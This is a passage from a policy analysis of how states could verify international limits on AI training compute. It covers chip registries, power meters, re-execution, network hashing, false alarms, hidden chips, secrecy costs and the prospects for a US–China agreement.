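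A matching result is not conclusive either, because an operator might construct a false record that passes. Baker and colleagues list further tests, such as whether the operator trained on its data in a verifiably random order, and whether each saved copy of the model shows the most memorisation of the data it processed last. Researchers have run only limited experiments on such tests, and the random-order test does not suit reinforcement learning that generates its data during training.

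Re-execution and compute accounting also depend on each other. Compute accounting relies on declarations verified by re-execution, and it limits the spare computation an operator has for constructing false ones. A weakness in either check weakens the other, so a verifier shouldn't count them as independent checks.

Network records provide evidence that doesn't come from the operator's own files. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device calculates *hashes* of all the data that passes through it. A hash is a short code that no longer matches the data if anyone changes it. The verifier receives only the hashes and their timestamps, while the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must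 send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

The sampling formula applies here too. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges would have a 96% chance of revealing false reporting of 0.1% of records, however much traffic the site has. Suppose the example site sends out 20 terabytes a day, or 1,800 in 90 days. A secretly trained model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, or roughly 0.11% of that traffic. If all records are the same size, 3,200 challenges would have a 97% chance of including part of the model. A site with ten times the traffic would need ten times as many challenges to have the same chance of sampling part of a model that size.

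The device would not detect the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop an operator from secretly moving the results out of the building, and they leave re-execution and physical monitoring of the site to others. But if the operator kept the new model inside and used it to answer requests, the answers would still pass through the device, and a rerun with the declared model should fail to reproduce them. Network records would also help to interpret the meter readings, because a site that draws full power for weeks while handling few requests is probably doing more than inference for outside users.

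The network device is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Re-execution needs a computing site that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan combines special hardware at the data centres with a jointly checked site for analysis. They based this judgement on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

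### Ninety days at the example site

Suppose two countries adopt the declaration rule from the War on the Rocks proposal, with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The operator of the example site declares one run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It also declares inference totalling 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a model with 100 billion parameters to process 30 trillion tokens. These workloads and the readings below are invented, but their sizes are realistic.

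The registry lists 10,000 H100s. Inspectors count the servers and compare 300 randomly chosen serial numbers with the list. If 1% of the chips were missing, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips could run for 21.6 million chip-hours. According to the rack meters, chips were off or idle for 1.6 million of these, which leaves 20 million in use.

The site's main meter records 20,500 MWh. If a busy chip and its share of the site use 1 kWh an hour, and an idle one uses 0.3 kWh, the total should be 20,480 MWh. The two figures differ by only 20 MWh, so there is no sign of extra chips. A 0.35% error in the main meter would be about 72 MWh, or 72,000 busy chip-hours, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

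The verifier then subtracts the declared work. At first it uses the highest efficiencies it considers plausible, 50% for training and 20% for inference. After rerunning samples on its own H100s, it finds that the operator's code reaches 42% and 17%.

| Chip-hours, in millions | First estimate | After re-execution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips for 90 days | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Off or idle | −1.6 | −1.6 |
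| Declared training | −5.6 | −6.6 |
| Declared inference | −8.3 | −9.8 |
| Work lost to breakdowns | not yet known | −0.7 |
| **Unexplained** | **6.1** | **2.9** |

The allowance for breakdowns is based on Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (cited in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). At the same rate, 5,000 chips training for 55 days would have about 130 interruptions. If each one wastes an hour on every chip, the run loses about 0.7 million chip-hours. The operator's logs should show when these interruptions happened, and the rack meters should show matching drops in power.

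The 2.9 million unexplained chip-hours account for about 2,900 MWh, 14% of the site's electricity. At 50% efficiency, they would be enough for 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The site could have carried out an undeclared run of more than five times the declaration threshold, so the verifier sends inspectors.

Suppose the operator then produces records showing that many small experiments, which it did not have to declare, used 2.5 million chip-hours. Inspectors rerun a sample and find no discrepancies. The remaining 0.4 million chip-hours are too few for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the verifier can close the inquiry. The operator was honest throughout, but the first estimate left enough time unexplained for a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, larger than the declared run.

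How often the verifier needs inspectors depends on the compute limit. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, the verifier has to explain all but 2.8% of the chip-hours in use. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, it could leave 28% unexplained, so it would not have needed inspectors after re-execution. The site could not reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

The unexplained hours also accumulate over time and across sites. If 0.4 million remain every quarter, the year's total is enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a long training run can continue from one accounting period into the next. Ten such sites would have enough unexplained hours for about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a single quarter. The verifier must therefore carry the remainder forward and add it up across all of a state's sites. For a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, this accounting would work for one site over a few months, but probably not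 for a whole country over a year.

### How many false alarms inspectors could handle

Alongside the quarterly account, the verifier may have a monitor that raises an alarm when the power pattern looks wrong. Its usefulness depends partly on how often honest sites set it off.

Kimpson's H200 monitor had a rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, independent monitors on 10,000 chips at one site would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or 27,000 a day. The rate is uncertain. When he tried other rules for how many suspicious stretches should trigger an alarm, the same recordings produced at most six false alarms.

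Inspectors could cope with a site-level monitor that gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days. Across 500 sites, this would produce one false alarm every two days, or about 180 a year. If each takes four inspectors a week to resolve, the verifier needs around 16 full-time inspectors to handle them. The simulated site meter came close to this rate, with three false alarms in 2,000 days (0.15%).

The false-alarm rate per chip would have to fall by a factor of 27 million for chip monitors at 500 such sites to produce a total of one false alarm every two days. A better approach is to ignore isolated alarms. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, about three of a site's 10,000 chips will be in alarm at any moment. A rule that requires 100 chips to be in alarm at once would almost never be triggered by chance. It would miss training on fewer chips, but 99 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would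 need more than nine months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

This calculation assumes that the false alarms are independent. A software update could trigger many at once by changing the power pattern of thousands of chips, and so could a gap in the reference recordings. If the recordings for every chip left out idle time, as in one of Kimpson's tests, all the monitors would raise the alarm whenever demand fell.

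An alarm is weak evidence of secret training, even when there are few enough alarms to manage. If one of the 500 sites trains in secret each year and the monitor detects it, only one alarm in about 180 is genuine. A second source of evidence would help inspectors choose where to go first. If honest sites have too many unexplained chip-hours in 5% of quarters, independently of the alarms, only about nine of the year's false alarms would fall in those quarters. In practice, the two may well be related, since an unfamiliar workload could cause both a false alarm and unexplained chip-hours.

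### From an alarm to a finding

Nuclear inspectors have long worked with accounts that don't balance. At plants that process uranium or plutonium in bulk, the recorded and measured amounts almost always differ slightly, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes and filters. If the difference is larger than the expected error, the IAEA treats it as an anomaly and looks for an explanation before drawing conclusions.

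The IAEA's usual response to some unclear findings is "to re-establish the physical inventory", which it describes as "time consuming and costly" (quoted by Baker and colleagues). Inspectors at a data centre could do the same for hardware by recounting every chip. The nearest substitutes for a recount of the computation itself are saved copies of models, network records and meter logs, so an agreement must require operators to keep these long enough for inspectors to check them.

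Baker and colleagues set out increasingly severe responses to an unclear finding. The verifier could first ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in past arms control agreements. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it could investigate the site more closely by rerunning more of the declared work, checking more chips or interviewing more staff. It could then ask for access that the agreement does not normally allow, such as reading the operator's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the chips be switched off during the investigation.

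Demands to switch off should be rare if most alarms are false. Stopping the example site costs $480,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour, a rental price Baker and colleagues use elsewhere. But a consultation that takes weeks is too slow for a strict limit, since the site needs only about three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors stationed permanently at the largest sites could resolve many alarms within hours. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a precedent in the United States, where the nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

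The agreement also has to define what counts as a failure to cooperate. In nuclear safeguards, according to Baker and colleagues, inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. A similar rule for data centres would let the verifier act when an operator cannot produce the data behind a hash or will not let inspectors count its chips, even if nobody can show what the chips computed. The IAEA reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and leaves states to decide on any punishment. Separating verification from punishment in this way would make it easier for the verifier to ask about every anomaly, because a question would not amount to an accusation.

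### Chips nobody declared

None of this accounting covers chips outside the registry. There could be many of them, since Epoch AI had placed only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips at known sites and had not traced 4.5 million to a specific company. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million of those 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

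These figures overstate how many chips a state could hide. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, whereas governments in an agreement could demand sales records and inspect buildings. But a small fraction of the chips would be enough for a violation. One per cent of the 4.5 million chips is 45,000. If a state secretly gathered that many, and they were as fast as H100s, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 hours at 40% of their top speed. Accounting for the last few per cent of chip-hours at declared sites adds little while a gap of this size remains.

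Finding such a site would depend mostly on people and intelligence. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and many people on a project of that size might notice something wrong. Scher suggests paying informants, as the US financial regulator does with 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and offering asylum to them and their families. He also considers short-notice inspections of undeclared buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request one at any facility in another member state, which may not refuse, but no state has done so. Governments may find a formal challenge too hostile to make on uncertain evidence, so an AI agreement would probably need a milder procedure as well.

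Scher considers clusters of about eight H100s effectively undetectable. Such a cluster would need almost ten years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it hardly threatens a limit on large training runs. It matters more for research, because better algorithms reduce the computation that a dangerous model requires. According to a study that Scher cites, about half of the new algorithms used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took no more computing power to develop than eight H100s provide.

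States could also build undeclared sites in unusual places, such as the seabed. Teague and colleagues found seabed data centres comparatively unlikely, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs by hand, but did not rule them out.

Tracking new chips would at least stop the gap from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies can make the essential parts. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these factories could record each chip when it is made and follow it to a declared facility. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. The registry would have to match the factories' output, minus the chips that inspectors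 had seen destroyed.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if production tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, because no new ones can reach undeclared sites. They expect secret factories for frontier chips to remain impractical for the next few years. The first count of existing chips is therefore especially important. A hidden stock would shrink as chips failed, but each surviving chip would become more useful as algorithms improved. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, 45,000 hidden chips could do after two years what would have taken 405,000 at the start.

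## Secrecy, cost and political acceptance

A state that lets a rival meter its data centres also reveals information unrelated to compliance. How much it reveals depends on how detailed the readings are and how close the meter is to the chips.

### What the readings disclose

Hourly totals from the 10 MW example site reveal its size and how busy it is. A rival would see new halls come into service, breakdowns lasting hours, and perhaps the start and end of a large training run. Satellite images already give a rough figure for the size of a large site, but its activity is much harder to see from outside. Readings from all of a country's sites would be more sensitive. According to the article in War on the Rocks, patterns of outages could show how reliable a national computing base is, and a monitor could learn how quickly the state can mobilise it.

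A record with two or more readings a second can also reveal the work schedule, including how long each training step takes and when a run slows down, crashes or restarts. A rival could use the step time to estimate the number of parameters in the model multiplied by the number of tokens it processes per step. If 10,000 H100s run at 40% of their top speed and each step takes one second, they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per step, and the usual formula gives a product of about 6.7 × 10¹⁷. The model might have 100 billion parameters and process 6.7 million tokens per step, or have twice as many parameters and process half as many tokens. The rival couldn't tell which, but it could use the length of the run to roughly estimate the total computation. Many developers keep that total secret, but a compute cap limits the same total, so demonstrating compliance means providing evidence of it.

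Probes on individual chips might reveal the model itself. Gargiulo and Kulp list experiments that used physical signals to recover a neural network's design and parameters. Anyone with a model's parameters can run it without paying to train it. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from mixture-of-experts models, a common type in which each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network. Kimpson and colleagues cite further work that recovered model designs from chips' physical emissions.

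Most of these experiments were designed to extract secrets. They don't establish that a probe installed for verification would pick up enough to reveal them. Gargiulo and Kulp have published all 1,610 of their recordings, so other researchers could test this. It would be especially useful to know whether the 39,000 readings a second their software needs reveal less than the 10 million a second they took.

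### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, which would also give them a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also had other disagreements, and they never agreed on the full ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks.

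Negotiators of an AI agreement would face similar choices, such as how many meter readings per second to release and how many unexplained chip-hours to tolerate. Engineers can calculate what a verifier would detect in each case, but governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept.

Some technologies make this bargain easier than others. The War on the Rocks article cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. An AI data centre falls between the two because the site is conspicuous, but the same chips may serve paying customers or intelligence analysts.

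If better software could find hidden training in less detailed data, states could release less. But similar software could also extract more secrets from whatever they did release, and a rival can store old readings until it has better tools. The table shows what each level of detail reveals and what it can be used for.

| Data released | What a rival learns | Checks it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly site totals and peaks | size, activity, long outages | shutdown, capacity cap |
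| Hourly rack totals | also how the operator divides its chips between jobs | chip-hour accounting |
| Two or more site readings a second | timing of training steps, crashes and restarts | search for a training rhythm |
| Recordings from chip probes | possibly the model's design or parameters | kind of work on each chip |
| One pass or fail a day | very little, unless there is an alarm | whichever test the device runs |

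### Releasing totals or a single result

The simplest remedy is to release only totals. This would barely weaken some checks. A verifier can confirm a shutdown from hourly figures and count busy chip-hours from rack totals. For a compute cap, the hidden-compute bound uses only total energy, so withholding the rest of the record would not change it. But the verifier would lose any improvement that Kimpson and colleagues hope to get from a detailed record.

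Hourly totals would make it impossible to look for a training rhythm, because each total averages over thousands of training steps. An agreement that bans training but allows only hourly totals to be released would therefore have to rely on chip accounting, re-execution and inspectors.

A second remedy keeps the detailed readings but lets only a machine process them. An on-site device that both sides have built or examined would run the test for training on each day's 172,800 readings and release only a pass or fail. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed similar equipment for nuclear disarmament, which would measure a classified warhead component and show inspectors only a red or green light, but they never put it into routine use.

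Both sides could examine the software openly. Kimpson and colleagues assumed in their detection study that the operator already knew the method, its settings and the alarm threshold, so publishing these would not lower their reported detection rates.

Calibration is harder because the threshold has to come from recordings of that site when it was not training AI models. If the recordings are faulty, the device may pass everything, and inspectors who see only a "pass" would have to rely on their own test runs to find out.

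A "fail" also puts secrecy at risk, because inspectors need to know what caused it. The agreement could let them open only the few minutes of readings that triggered the alarm. With false alarms on 0.1% of days, an honest site would have to reveal such readings about once every three years, which seems a tolerable loss of secrecy. The full record could stay on the site under a joint seal, with the verifier holding a hash of it, as in the network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose. This would prevent the rival from reading the record and the operator from changing it unnoticed.

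The War on the Rocks article proposes a general standard for such arrangements, called filterability. It requires that evidence of compliance be separable from everything else, and that the inspected state be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. The article treats it as conjecture whether this can be done for AI data centres against a hostile state. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, because computers at the jointly checked site in their plan could analyse sensitive records without showing them to either government.

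### Military and classified sites

Armies and intelligence agencies will be the least willing to accept these measures. Classified sites with no AI chips are a problem mainly for a declaration rule based on megawatts, but some classified sites will have thousands of AI chips. An agreement could exclude these sites, count their chips without monitoring how they are used, or allow some monitoring under special restrictions.

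Excluding sites is the easiest option to negotiate and the most damaging, because a state could put any number of chips in a site that nobody may inspect. Drafters could limit the exemption to, say, 1,000 chips per state, but enforcing that limit would require someone to count the chips at the excluded sites.

The New START treaty let American and Russian inspectors count the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' shape. Inspectors at a classified data centre could similarly count chips in covered racks without learning what the chips were used for. The verifier would then have to assume the worst about how the state used them. Running at 40% of their top speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month and 10²⁶ in about eight years. Counting alone might therefore be enough to enforce a high limit if the exempt sites are small, but it can't enforce the limits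 in the MIRI draft.

*Managed access* lets inspectors enter a site but allows the host to hide what is unrelated to the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may cover equipment, turn off computer screens and restrict inspectors to randomly chosen rooms. It must then make every reasonable effort to show compliance in some other way. At a data centre, inspectors might enter the electrical rooms but not the data halls, and the meter might release only totals.

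Even totals could reveal too much about a military site, because a sudden rise in computing might give away preparations for an operation. Releasing one figure a month, some weeks late, would hide the timing. This would be adequate for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the example site needs more than nine months to reach, but useless for the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the site could reach ten times over in a month.

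Any special treatment also reveals to the rival which sites are military. The War on the Rocks article lists this among the things a monitor might learn, and a state may worry that it is handing over a list of targets. The problem is worse at commercial data centres that also do military work, because a state that wants to protect that work would have to restrict access to the whole building or move the work into separate halls.

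### Cost, time and who would run the meters

There appears to be no public estimate of the cost of metering every declared facility in a country, including calibration, seals, inspectors and analysis. By a rough calculation, the meters themselves would probably be cheap compared with the chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the example site's chips cost $310 million. Even if each of 600 rack meters cost $5,000 to buy and install, a deliberately high guess, the total would be $3 million, or 1% of the cost of the chips. Most racks have two power feeds, so electricians could probably fit the meters on one feed at a time and keep the servers running.

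The rest of the system could cost more. A trusted cluster of 256 H100s for re-execution would cost about $8 million at the same price. Staff could cost even more. Gargiulo and Kulp think probes on chips would probably require the regulator to monitor continuously on site. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so one post at each of 500 sites would need 2,500 inspectors, roughly the size of the IAEA's entire staff.

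Coarse power monitoring could start now, but counters inside the chips that record operations directly would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them, so a programme that started today would finish between 2032 and 2034. Across his survey, Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready, with power meters an exception only for the simplest checks.

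Nobody has settled who would run the meters. Baker and colleagues leave open whether the verifier would be a government body or a third party, but the choice affects secrecy. If each country reads the other's meters, it gets all of its rival's readings directly. A joint body, as in the War on the Rocks and MIRI proposals, could keep the readings from both governments, but it would hold sensitive data on every large AI site, and both governments would have reason to spy on it. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification can concentrate information and power.

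### Would governments agree?

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues find a plausible way to address every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical methods until research advances substantially. Both conclusions are about what states could check, and a government may refuse a check even if it would work.

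Baker and colleagues give two reasons why governments might accept monitoring. A frightening event can bring rivals together quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Governments may also benefit commercially. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and if it could verify how buyers used the chips, it could replace some of the bans with narrower rules. A buyer might well accept a meter in exchange for better hardware.

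Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the US firm Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators and came away doubting that the US and China will agree to an AI treaty. In a podcast interview with Liron Shapira, Jeremie Harris called a treaty "a non-starter" because ratification would require a two-thirds majority in the Senate. He also said that the United States doesn't yet have the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped. The brothers expect a deal only after an AI incident kills many people, and they expect Trump and Xi to make it directly.

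The US Senate is a serious obstacle to a formal treaty, but a president can make some agreements without it. President Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran for ratification, although it gave the IAEA extensive access. A later president can also withdraw from such an agreement, as President Trump did three years later. A state might therefore hesitate to open its data centres under one, since it can't take back what its rival has already learned.

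Several American analysts oppose binding AI agreements altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against them in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and voluntary norms but advises US negotiators never to accept binding commitments or "verifiable metrics". In May, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, saw "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The US and China have since agreed to a dialogue and an incident-reporting channel, but Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that neither includes verification or enforcement.

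Chinese officials may be no keener. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that they see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". At talks in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to export controls. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, recalls in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that China sought geopolitical advantage. He thinks its position may have shifted, because more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and China's own strong models have given it confidence. These are all American accounts of Chinese motives, so they should carry less weight than statements from Beijing would.

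The Harrises' expectation that a disaster must come first has some support in history. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within about nine months, the two had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. But the deadlock over whether to allow three or seven inspections also came after the crisis, and neither 1963 agreement let inspectors in. An AI disaster might likewise lead to a quick deal that avoids intrusive checks, especially if nobody has tested the equipment for them.

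Agreement also depends on how valuable each side thinks a lead in AI is. The War on the Rocks article assumes that neither country expects a small advantage to become a lasting monopoly. If the leading country did expect that, it would have little reason to accept monitoring, however well the meters protected its secrets.

People who disagree about whether a treaty is needed can still support preparing for one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, make faster development of verification technology one of seven priorities. They are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they chose measures that would have few downsides if the risks turned out to be small. The Harrises also want enforcement tools ready before a crisis.

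ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a wide gap between AI safety advocates and people who have negotiated with China. In Plan A, a scenario from advocates, the United States and China declare their computing and pause training by 2029. ChinaTalk recommends that the governments begin with one or two tractable subjects. A metering trial at one commercial data centre in each country, with hourly electricity totals and no legal commitments, might qualify.

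The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but it remained unratified for years, partly because the United States doubted it could verify the limit. In 1988 each side used its own instruments to measure an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force two years later, and its checks included on-site measurement.
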